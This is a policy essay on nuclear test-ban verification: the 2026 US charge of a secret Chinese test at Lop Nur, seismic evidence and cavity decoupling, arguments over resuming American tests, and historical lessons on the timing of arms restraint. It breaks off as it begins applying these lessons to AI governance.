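Satellite pictures added to the suspicion. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach 2026), a paper for the German research institute SWP, describes new roads, power lines, explosives stores and tunnels built between 2020 and 2024 at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. But Russia and the United States have also been building at their own sites. Subcritical experiments need tunnels and cables too, so pictures of construction cannot show which kind of test a country is planning.

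On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War", his administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast episode, that the Pentagon does not test nuclear warheads. The Energy Department tests them constantly, using methods that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon does test missiles, and Russia had just tested a cruise missile and a torpedo, both nuclear-powered, so Trump might have meant delivery systems. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear this up. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the announcement.

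Three months later, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave an official explanation. In a speech that American diplomats circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese nuclear tests. Taken literally, "an equal basis" would then mean tests of a few hundred tons at most, but DiNanno did not say how large an American test might be. Later that month another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, indicated that Trump was serious about testing, according to a news agency report on SpaceWar.

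The United States was also backing away from the treaty. In late 2025 it cast the only vote against a CTBT resolution in a UN General Assembly committee. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) quotes the US explanation that the country was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and so could not support calls for others to ratify.

By then the American and Russian governments had each made their restraint depend on what others did. Putin had promised not to test unless the United States tested first, and Trump wanted to match Russia and China. Similarly, according to Rombach, the 1992 moratorium in American law allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests. On these terms, restraint can end even if no one has openly tested, because a government only has to believe, or say it believes, that a rival has tested in secret.

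### The charge about Lop Nur

The day after New START expired, DiNanno said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He identified one test, on 22 June 2020, but gave neither its yield nor any measurements. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT.

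The same day, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, answered that its network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and that closer analysis had not changed the finding. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement in rejecting the charge on 11 February, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February Yeaw added that the explosion had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd then disclosed that the network had in fact recorded "two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart". Both were far below the 500-ton level, he said, so the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

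Floyd's two statements are compatible, because a seismic network can record an event without being able to identify it. The CTBTO promises to detect a nuclear explosion of 500 tons or more anywhere in the world, but near a known test site, analysts can also compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions there. A 2020 report from a research centre at Livermore, which Liang quotes, concluded that such comparisons might reveal explosions of "a few tons" or less. Floyd (2026) later told diplomats, in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, that they would be amazed how small an event the network could register, but that it could not determine the origin of every event it recorded. Still, Li's defence looked weaker after 17 February, because he had relied on a statement that did not mention the two events.

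Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, reported that it had independently found a small signal at 9:18 from the region of Lop Nur. The signal had strong P-waves and weaker shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but NORSAR warned that a natural earthquake can look similar, especially "when observations are limited to a single high-quality station". NORSAR also could not locate the source precisely, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test.

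Yeaw was more confident when he spoke in Geneva on 23 February. He called the event a "probable explosion" at the test site, recorded by the network's station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, and said it fitted neither an earthquake nor mining. He described it as a single explosion, whereas mines usually fire charges one after another. He admitted some countries might not trust American assessments and said he believed "more will be coming".

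Rodgers and Bermudez compared a satellite image of the tunnels at the northern end of Lop Nur from 26 March 2020 with one from 25 June, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They also searched several geological databases and found no event at the site. The only notable earthquake that day was about 200 kilometres away and more than an hour after the alleged test. This was weak evidence against a test, as they recognised. Lop Nur is large, an underground test need not leave a visible mark, and the databases did not include a signal that the CTBTO and NORSAR both found.

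Chinese officials did not address the charge directly at first, then called it groundless. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 11 February that the United States was fabricating "pretexts for its own resumption of nuclear tests". The ministry repeated its denial in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, after Floyd disclosed the two events. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, China never commented on the events themselves.

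Rombach thinks China's failure to offer a convincing explanation makes the charge more credible. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but China has always been secretive about its weapons programme, and it would probably have been just as silent about a legal subcritical experiment or a large chemical explosion. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, argues that the charge should be taken seriously because the intelligence assessments date from the Biden administration and members of Congress cleared to see such material have not disputed them. This makes it less likely that Trump's officials invented the charge to justify testing, although silence from Congress is poor evidence that the analysts were right.

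The public evidence shows that the ground shook, probably near Lop Nur, and that the cause may well have been an explosion, but not that it was a nuclear one. The American government may have better evidence that it keeps secret to protect its sources, but it has been wrong about a rival's tests before. In the 1980s it accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation" largely because it had misread the geology of Kazakhstan.

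### How a cavity muffles an explosion

When testers set off a bomb packed tightly in rock, the shock wave crushes and cracks the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which sends out strong seismic waves. To decouple an explosion, they dig a large chamber and set off the bomb inside it. The hot gas spreads through the chamber, so it puts much less pressure on the walls. If the chamber is big enough, the walls flex and spring back without breaking. Most of the energy stays in the chamber as heat and pressure, and much less travels away as seismic waves.

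Decoupling is practical only for small tests. Ten times the yield puts ten times as much energy into the gas, so testers need a chamber with about ten times the volume to keep the pressure the same. They also have to remove the rock without attracting attention and stop radioactive gas from leaking out.

Testing in an underground cavity can reduce an explosion's apparent yield, which is the yield that distant seismometers seem to record. The largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The National Research Council's 2012 study expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock.

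| Real yield | Apparent yield in a salt cavity | Apparent yield in a rock cavity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 1.4 tons | 2.5 to 5 tons |
| 300 tons | 4.3 tons | 7.5 to 15 tons |
| 1,000 tons | 14 tons | 25 to 50 tons |

Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that Lop Nur is well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang notes that China conducted its earlier tests there in granite and other rock, so the lower decoupling factors are probably a better guide. Testers also could not know the factor in advance. The 2012 study called this uncertainty "a difficult technical challenge", because a government that expected a factor of 40 and got 10 would produce a signal four times as large as planned.

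Formulas that seismologists fitted to Cold War tests can be used to estimate a yield from the magnitude of 2.75. The formula for Semipalatinsk, in neighbouring Kazakhstan, gives log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about −2.27, which is a yield of about 5 tons. The Nevada formula gives about 36 tons. Both results are very rough because the formulas are based on much larger explosions. Rombach attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department. However, according to a news report reprinted in Jewish World Review, Yeaw said the yield was unclear because China had tried to hide the test.

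All of these figures assume that the explosive was packed tightly in rock. If it was in a rock cavity, an apparent yield of 10 tons would mean a real yield of 200 to 400 tons. Rombach argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in legal weapons experiments are much smaller.

This argument is circular, because the only reason to multiply 10 tons by 20 or 40 is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test in a cavity. Without that assumption, the signal fits 10 tons of ordinary explosive. In 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off chemical charges of only 9 tons in Kazakhstan that registered at about magnitude 3.1, larger than the Lop Nur event.

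Rombach also argues that the chamber collapsed after the explosion and that the falling rock produced the second signal. A collapse could explain two events twelve seconds apart, but NORSAR and the CTBTO, which analysed the recordings, did not conclude that one occurred. It would also suggest that the chamber had worked badly, since good decoupling depends on walls that do not break.

### What a test that small could teach

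The value of a test depends heavily on its yield. Liang summarises what the National Research Council thought a state could learn from tests it managed to hide.

| Yield | Possible uses |
|---|---|
| Barely above the start of a chain reaction | Safety tests, checks on computer models, validation of some simple fission designs |
| Under 100 tons | Safety tests and development of low-yield fission weapons without boosting |
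| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs, validation of some untested ones, proof tests of compact weapons |

The size of the June 2020 event therefore matters as much as its cause. If it was a nuclear explosion of 10 tons, China learned something about safety or simple battlefield weapons. If the explosion was 300 tons, China could have tested an improved implosion design, which might help it build smaller warheads.

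China has practical reasons to want very small tests. It has conducted only 45 known tests and recorded them with poorer instruments than the United States used. By Rombach's count, its arsenal has grown in recent years from 300 to 600 warheads. The Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing weapons of less than 10 kilotons, which it could use in a regional war. Smaller warheads would also let China fit more on each missile.

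Rodgers and Bermudez offer some less threatening explanations. China might have been checking that a warhead would not explode in an accident. It might have been studying what a hidden test looks like so that it could detect those of other countries. Or a safety test might have gone wrong, as the American test Coulomb-C did in December 1957, unexpectedly releasing the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT. Rombach doubts that China was testing safety, since 200 to 400 tons would be unusually high for such a test, but that figure again depends on assuming decoupling. An accident is hard to reconcile with the American claim that China has a continuing programme of such tests.

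A deliberate nuclear explosion would in any of these cases violate the zero-yield standard, which makes no exception for safety or research. But it would not give China a new thermonuclear warhead.

### A practice explosion and talk of visits

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large chemical explosive charge in a tunnel in Nevada to learn what a decoupled test looks like from outside. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American warhead programme, announced the experiment the same day. It listed among the instruments seismometers, sensors for sound too low to hear, electromagnetic sensors and samplers for tracer chemicals, which showed how gas moves out of the chamber (NNSA 2026). According to Sputnik's *美國在內華達州實施爆炸以演練偵測秘密核試驗* (2026), a Russian state media report, an NNSA official later said the charge went off in an artificial chamber 300 metres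 down.

The experiment might help analysts recognise a hidden test in future and reinterpret the recordings from June 2020, but it cannot supply readings from stations that recorded nothing then. It also cannot build as much trust as the joint experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's tests. In its announcement, NNSA treated the Chinese test as an established fact, and governments that doubt this have little reason to accept American conclusions unless they can examine the data.

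A visit to Lop Nur would be more persuasive. On 6 October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. China had raised the idea that year, and the discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to AsiaOne's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, CNN reports* (2026), a Reuters account of the story. The United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026). Reuters could not verify the CNN report. On 9 October a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry said it did not match the facts, as Phoenix Television reported in *中美是否将互访核设施？* (2026), but she did not say which part was wrong.

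In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball recalls that campaigners proposed voluntary checks at test sites in 2005, long before the current dispute, and that some governments called the proposal premature. The Biden administration later invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but Russia and China declined. Kimball now wants the nuclear powers to work out technical measures that would show there are no secret low-yield tests. Rombach suggests sharing more data from monitoring stations and giving notice of large underground civil explosions.

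Visits would do more to prevent new disputes than to settle the old one. Most of the radioactive xenon from a 2020 test would have decayed within a few months. Longer-lived debris would still be in the chamber, but inspectors would need to know where to drill and get China's permission. Regular visits, with instruments left in place between them, could show whether later explosions at the site were nuclear.

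Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest, more radically, that if the United States is determined to test, it should negotiate an agreement that allows very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. They admit that this would weaken the ban, but prefer it to secret and escalating tests. But 500 tons is the limit the Pentagon wanted in 1995, and it is high enough for work on better implosion designs. The agreement would also let China do openly, with good instruments, what it is now accused of doing secretly underground.

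Other governments have not agreed on whom to blame. Before the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the European Union had called for criticism of Russia for withdrawing its ratification. Non-aligned countries were reluctant to single out Russia, but they condemned moves towards new tests, in language aimed at the United States. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira thought it impossible for the conference to name any country. The United States relies on data from a station in the CTBTO's network for its case against China, but its 2026 payment to the organisation was still outstanding in August of that year, according to Rombach.

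### Whether the United States should test again

Supporters of new American tests argue on technical as well as political grounds. They say that the plutonium cores of American warheads are ageing while the weapons around them are being modernised, and that the computer models scientists use to check them still depend on Cold War data. Before the 2024 election the Heritage Foundation called for an immediate return to testing.

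The political argument is that the moratorium is unfair if Russia and China test in secret, because it then restrains only the United States. DiNanno made this complaint about arms control in general, and quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that what matters after a violation is whether the violator suffers for it. Some officials in Trump's first administration also thought that a test, or the threat of one, might force China to negotiate, but others in the White House dismissed the idea as impractical.

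The technical argument for new nuclear explosive tests is weak. Rombach finds no unresolved problem in the American arsenal that urgently requires a nuclear explosion to solve. A full test mainly shows that a weapon works, while laser, X-ray and subcritical experiments help scientists understand why it works. The United States has carried out 34 subcritical experiments since the moratorium began and plans to raise the rate to three a year by the end of the decade. Ageing is a real worry, but one successful explosion would reveal little about how the same type of warhead will behave twenty years later.

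Fairness is a better reason, because an agreement that only one side keeps will not last. But a new round of tests would probably help the countries the United States wants to punish. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Ten more tests each would add 22 percent to China's total and about 1 percent to the American total. Test counts measure knowledge only roughly, but China would also gain from modern instruments, which it lacked for most of its earlier tests.

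The case is less clear for Russia, which inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests. Rombach expects Russia, too, to gain more than the United States. That judgement must rest on the American lead in simulation, because ten tests would add little to either country's total. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested much less, so each could learn a great deal if an American test gave it an excuse to resume.

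This argument holds even if the charge against China is true. A government that tests in secret has to dig a chamber for every explosion, keep the yield small and risk discovery. If the United States began testing openly, China could stop hiding and test at the yields it needs for compact thermonuclear weapons. If the charge is false, an American test would end a halt that China has kept since 1996. Either way, American tests would remove limits on China that still have some effect. Supporters of American testing can reply that visible tests would strengthen deterrence, but Russia and China already have every reason to believe that American weapons work.

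New underground tests would also face practical obstacles. They could shake the tall buildings of Las Vegas, which has grown a great deal since 1992, and both parties need Nevada in presidential elections. Kimball expects substantial opposition from the public and Congress. The United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that any new test could set off another arms race, the Associated Press reported.

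A test would also take time to arrange. Rombach cites a Clinton-era directive under which the United States could hold a simple test with few instruments within six to ten months, a fully instrumented one in two to three years, and tests to develop a new weapon in up to five years. The quickest test would collect the least data, so it would serve mainly as a political signal. If preparations had begun when Trump made his announcement in October 2025, the United States could have held such a test by the end of August 2026. By early December, no American nuclear test or date for one had become public.

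## What changes when restraint comes late

The table below compares seven attempts to restrain nuclear weapons or their testing. The attempts of 1949 and 1952 never got beyond secret discussions in Washington. The four from 1958 onwards came late, after both superpowers had hydrogen bombs.

| Attempt and result | Knowledge of the harm | Rivals' capability | Visible from outside? | Substitute | Who stood to lose | What stayed legal |
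|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946, international control of atomic energy: no agreement | Two destroyed cities | Only the United States had bombs | No, not without access to mines and plants | None of similar power | The American and Soviet bomb programmes | Licensed research, and American bombs until the last stage |
| 1949, a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb: never offered | Calculations only | Neither side had one, but the United States led in atomic bombs | A test probably, research no | More atomic bombs | Backers of a project that had barely begun | Atomic bombs |
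| 1952, a promise never to hold a first hydrogen bomb test: never offered | Calculations only | Neither side had tested one, but the United States was months ahead | Yes, from debris | Larger atomic bombs | Los Alamos and the air force | Atomic bombs, design work, untested devices |
| 1958, moratorium: lasted until 1961 | Disputed estimates of harm from fallout | Both superpowers had hydrogen bombs | In the air yes, underground not reliably | Laboratory work only | Weapons laboratories and armed forces | Building warheads, preparing tests |
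| 1963, ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space: in force | Strontium-90 in milk | Both had large arsenals, with the United States ahead | Yes, with weak spots in space | Underground tests | Laboratories and armed forces, which won promises in return | Underground tests, building warheads |
| 1974, 150-kiloton cap: observed from 1976, in force from 1990 | Little new harm at issue | Roughly equal | Yes, though analysts disputed the yields | Smaller tests | Designers of large warheads | Underground tests up to the cap |
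| 1996, ban on all nuclear explosions: signed, not in force | Well known, though most of the fallout was in the past | Equal for the United States and Russia, but China had tested far less | Large tests yes, very small ones no | Computer models, lasers, subcritical experiments | Laboratories, which won new budgets, and states that had tested little | Existing warheads, new missiles |

All four late attempts stopped at least some tests, and the earlier three stopped nothing. But the early proposals were also more ambitious. The 1946 plan would have taken uranium mines and bomb factories away from governments, while the 1963 treaty mostly moved testing underground. Comparing those two cases therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of ambition.

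The 1952 proposal is a fairer match for the 1963 treaty. Both dealt with explosions that other countries could detect from outside, so neither needed inspectors, and both left each side another way to build powerful bombs. American officials never presented the 1952 proposal to Moscow, but negotiators finished the 1963 treaty in ten days. By 1963 both countries had the hydrogen bomb, the public knew about fallout, Stalin was dead, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Any of these changes might explain the different result, and we can't tell which from a single pair of cases. The seven cases are also not independent, because they all belong to one rivalry and later negotiators learned from earlier failures.

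### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known theory of timing comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of how societies control technology. In 1980 he described a dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could predict the air pollution. When the pollution became obvious, industries and cities had already adjusted to the car, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

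Experience since 1980 has weakened the claim about foresight. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and gives off gases that chemists understand, so regulators can work out the risk before the engine spreads.

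In 1949, before anyone had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers foresaw its effects well enough to recommend restraint.

The experts who first predicted harm from fallout could not show the public any damage, and secrecy would have stopped them from trying. After the Bravo test in 1954, the public had evidence, because people could read about sick fishermen and radioactive milk. That evidence also influenced what governments banned. It concerned fallout rather than nuclear war, and in 1963 governments agreed to stop the tests that spread most of the fallout.

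Collingridge's other claim, that early control is easy, does not fit the nuclear cases, because a rival also had to choose restraint. He was writing about how a society controls its own technology, usually through a government that can give orders to companies. Truman could easily have stopped the American hydrogen bomb in January 1950, when it was only slightly entrenched, but he could not have stopped the Soviet one.

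Collingridge was right that late control is "costly and slow". Governments took 38 years to get from the first test ban talks to a treaty against all tests. Kennedy also had to make expensive promises to win the military's consent to the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar delay in pollution control, where countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The 1963 treaty likewise made nuclear testing cleaner without ending it. The article adds that catching up late counts as success only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. Fallout mostly met this condition, since radiation levels fell once the large atmospheric tests stopped, but nuclear war would not have.

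Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers who cite the dilemma often ignore the rest of Collingridge's work. Collingridge thought societies could escape the dilemma by keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes are easy to correct. Henry Smyth had made the same argument in 1949 against rushing into the hydrogen bomb. But the advice is awkward for arms control, because a halt that one government can easily reverse gives its rivals little protection, as Khrushchev showed by resuming tests in 1961.

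### Why states refuse to be inspected

Rival governments often fail to make arms agreements that would save both of them money. Each side fears that the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm an agreement may also see enough to help an attack.

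In their model, one state might build a new weapon and another wants to stop it. For an agreement to be possible, monitoring must reveal enough that the first state would probably get caught cheating and so does not try, but not so much that the second state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states cannot make a deal.

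They can avoid the problem if each can see enough from outside. If the cost of cheating is small enough to ignore, a deal without inspectors will hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side notices the work before it succeeds. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, which the state loses if the other side notices the work. G is what the state gains from having the weapon, compared with getting caught and punished.

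The more useful the forbidden weapon, the better the monitoring has to be. Suppose a round of secret work has a 10 percent chance of success. If G is four times S, the other side needs at least a one in three chance of detecting the work. If G is eight times S, it needs a 78 percent chance.

The 1963 treaty did well on both counts. Other countries could easily detect a test in the atmosphere, so τ was high. A government could learn most of the same things from a legal underground test, so it had little to gain by cheating and G was low. τ would have been much lower for a ban on small underground tests. The Americans wanted inspections to raise it, but Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover how weak his missile forces were.

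Coe and Vaynman found the same fear in Britain between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree to limit armies and aircraft, partly because civilian planes and factories could quickly be converted to military use. Inspectors could have checked compliance, but the head of the British navy worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because they needed to search the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived.

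Delay can make a treaty easier to verify. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when checking it would have required inspectors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which their satellites could by then count. Talks on medium-range missiles failed in the early 1980s, when the United States was asking for inspections anywhere at any time. The two countries reached agreement in 1987, after American officials found a way to monitor a missile factory with a sensor at its exit. The sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

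The 1952 proposal is harder to fit into this account, because American aircraft could already collect debris from a Soviet test. Coe and Vaynman might answer that the hydrogen bomb was so valuable that even very good monitoring would not have been enough, which is a plausible reason for Stalin to refuse. But no American with the power to decide ever studied whether a ban would be kept. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that adversaries need a reason to negotiate before anyone can work out how to enforce the result.

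Coe and Vaynman also play down domestic opposition. They think hawks can block agreements mainly because inspections are dangerous, and that if inspections were safe, a government could accept enough of them to satisfy even the most suspicious critic. The test ban talks are evidence against this, because better monitoring could not win over people who wanted to keep testing. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban no matter how many inspections it included, and in 1990 President Bush had the inspections he wanted but still declined to discuss tighter limits.

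Their theory therefore explains which tests the treaties covered better than it explains when governments wanted a treaty.

### Giving up what can be replaced

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) write in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that they know of no clear case in which the major powers limited their own work on an important military technology without having a substitute ready. Small countries have done so, but often under the protection of a large one.

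The main examples are two treaties that seem to contradict this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but germs could spread back to the attacker's own side, and the major powers had a better deterrent in nuclear weapons. British analysts had concluded that biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The convention has no inspections, because its signatories thought effective ones were impossible and did not regard cheating as a critical threat. The Soviet Union later violated it flagrantly. The other treaty, also from 1972, limited missile defences, which did not yet work well. The United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

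The argument fits the test bans fairly well. After the 1963 treaty the superpowers could still test underground, and after the 1974 treaty they could still conduct smaller underground tests. When they halted testing in 1958, their only substitute for explosions was laboratory work, and the halt lasted less than three years.

The 1996 treaty is a less clear case. American scientists could use computers to help maintain old warheads, but the programme was only two years old, nobody knew how well it would work, and it could not fully replace testing for new designs. China comes closest to being an exception, because it accepted the ban after 45 tests and had far less data than the United States for building computer models. But it had just finished a series of tests, already had thermonuclear warheads, and has never ratified the treaty. The United States also accuses it of testing in secret.

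In the early cases, having a substitute weapon was not enough to produce an agreement. In 1949 the United States could have built more atomic bombs instead of developing the hydrogen bomb. Two weeks after the Mike test in 1952, it tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, with nearly 40 times the Hiroshima yield. This would have been a formidable replacement for the hydrogen bomb, but the government wanted both weapons.

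The word "ready" also leaves room for hindsight. Once a government has given up a weapon, historians can nearly always find something that took its place, or decide that the weapon was never very powerful. A fair test of the claim would judge the substitute by what officials believed when they signed. The 1963 treaty fits the claim by that standard, since McNamara told the Senate in advance that underground testing would be good enough. The 1996 treaty fits less clearly, because many laboratory officials had said beforehand that they needed more tests.

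The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, ridicules the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. The test bans do not refute this criticism, but what a government considers critical can change. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little. They think this made the later treaties on warhead numbers possible.

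Testing also had diminishing returns, and because the ban came late, scientists could use data from past explosions to build the computer models that replaced tests. In 1952, American scientists had no thermonuclear explosion of any size to learn from. A country that has tested for decades can therefore stop with more confidence than one that has just begun. This difference made the 1996 ban easier for the United States to accept, and it is also why India considered the ban unfair.

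### Early bans that governments did accept

If governments mainly give up what they can do without, we would expect them to agree to early bans sometimes too, and they have done so at least three times.

Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and all nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and it allows observers from those states to visit any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these visits while its diplomats in Geneva were resisting inspectors on Soviet soil. Coe and Vaynman's argument explains the difference, because an observer in Antarctica would find no Soviet missile bases. The signatories also gave up very little under the ban, since none of them relied on Antarctica to fight a war.

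The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon, although missiles may still carry warheads through space on the way to a target. Both superpowers already had ground-based missiles, which were better than orbiting bombs. The missiles were easier to guard and always within range, whereas an orbiting bomb would pass over its target only at certain times. Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that verification was simple because space is transparent. That claim is too strong, because radar can track a satellite without showing what is inside it.

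Governments tested the limits of this ban when they saw a use for orbital weapons. The Soviet Union deployed a missile designed to send its warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit. American officials chose not to call this a violation. In 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied.

Blinding lasers are a better test of early restraint, because they were close to deployment. By 1995 the American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as optical equipment, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. That October negotiators in Vienna adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled the army's laser the same month. The protocol bans the use and transfer of these lasers,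 but not research or production. Armies can still use lasers to aim weapons, dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors, even if someone goes blind by accident.

The Red Cross and other campaigners could explain what blinding lasers would do without waiting for a war, since everyone understands blindness. Armies also had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and generals had reason to fear for their own troops' eyes if the weapon spread. The case shows that governments can act on a foreseeable harm before a weapon is in wide use, but not that they would do so for a weapon they thought could decide a war.

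Military value explains governments' acceptance of restraint better than timing does, and the case of biological weapons helps to separate the two. The United States already had stockpiles and an established programme when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but their low military value made this late restraint possible. Governments have thus accepted bans on weapons of low value both early and late. For weapons they valued highly, the early proposals of 1946, 1949 and 1952 all failed, and the late treaties restricted testing but not the weapons themselves.

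Timing did affect how much governments had to concede. The Pentagon could give up its blinding laser by cancelling one small project, while Kennedy had to promise the Joint Chiefs a vigorous testing programme and well-funded laboratories. The term "low value" needs some caution, however, because the army had wanted its laser until weeks before the ban. Officials may come to regard a weapon as unimportant partly because they have already decided to give it up.

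### Late for the bomb, early for the next design

Whether restraint comes early or late depends on what counts as the technology. In 1963 the bomb was eighteen years old, but many of the designs that would later be tested did not yet exist, and only four countries had tested a weapon. A test ban that comes late for the bomb still comes early for any design that needs testing and any country that has yet to build a weapon.

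This objection is serious and, for weapon designs, largely correct. In the 1980s, for example, the Livermore laboratory used underground tests to try to develop an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to destroy missiles in flight, but it never got the laser to work as a weapon. A country that keeps to the 1996 treaty cannot run further tests to finish developing one. It also cannot test more compact thermonuclear warheads, or other weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

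Negotiators did not have to predict any of these designs, because they banned nuclear explosions in general. The 1952 proposal covered only thermonuclear tests, so negotiators would have had to define one. A general ban is a practical way around the Collingridge dilemma, because regulators who cannot foresee which future products will be dangerous may still be able to identify a development step that many of them require. Explosive testing is an unusually suitable step to ban because other countries can often detect it.

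American officials had a working weapon both in 1952, when they rejected early restraint on the next design, and in 1996, when they accepted it, but they expected different things from further tests. The advisers of 1949 had expected the hydrogen bomb to be vastly more powerful than existing bombs. By 1996, what Coe and Vaynman call G had fallen, because no laboratory was promising a comparable jump and the Soviet Union, the rival most likely to make one, no longer existed.

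The record is worse for new nuclear states. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. To China in 1963 and India in 1996, a test ban looked like early restraint that the established powers had designed for everyone else. The Soviet Union had made a similar complaint about the American plan of 1946. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that some scholars think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons.

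That shared interest did not bind the countries that most wanted to test. China and France refused the 1963 treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea stayed out of the 1996 one. Most of the countries that did sign were not trying to build a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of the ban's strength. The better evidence of restraint comes from the established nuclear powers, which gave up openly testing new designs. They could do so because their old designs worked.

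### The differences that remain

Two of the six features in the table depend less on timing than they seem to. One is whether outsiders can detect a banned act, which depends mainly on the act itself. A hydrogen bomb test was detectable in 1952, while a very small underground test is still hard to identify. Timing matters somewhat because instruments improve, but a late ban on a hidden activity can be harder to check than an early ban on a conspicuous one.

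Rivals also did not need equal forces to reach agreement. In 1963 the United States had over four-fifths of the world's warheads. But every government that made the late agreements had a working weapon, so none had to rely on a treaty for its basic protection, as the Soviet Union would have had to in 1946. This difference probably mattered more than the exact balance of forces.

The substitutes were available partly because restraint came late. Engineers needed time to learn how to test underground, and the computer models of the 1990s depended on data from decades of explosions. But delay helps only if governments also come to think that they are giving up little, since in 1952 they had a good substitute for the hydrogen bomb and were not interested. Public evidence of harm also took time to emerge. It put pressure on governments, mainly over fallout, in a way that the secret forecasts of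 1949 could not.

The strongest differences are in who could block an agreement and how much it could still prevent. By 1963 the laboratories and armed forces had enough influence to demand compensation, and the treaty left them their weapons and a legal way to keep testing. In 1949 the hydrogen bomb had determined backers but almost no budget or staff, and stopping it would have required far fewer concessions. If both sides had observed a test ban from 1952, it could have prevented either from having a reliable hydrogen bomb. By 1963 both had hydrogen bombs, and a ban could only limit how they improved them.

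## How the precedent is used in arguments about artificial intelligence

### What writers take from nuclear history

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn on almost every part of nuclear history, from Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret to the regulation of power stations. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from this history for governing AI, and sorted them by the problem they address.

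| Problem | History that writers use | What they take from it |
|---|---|---|
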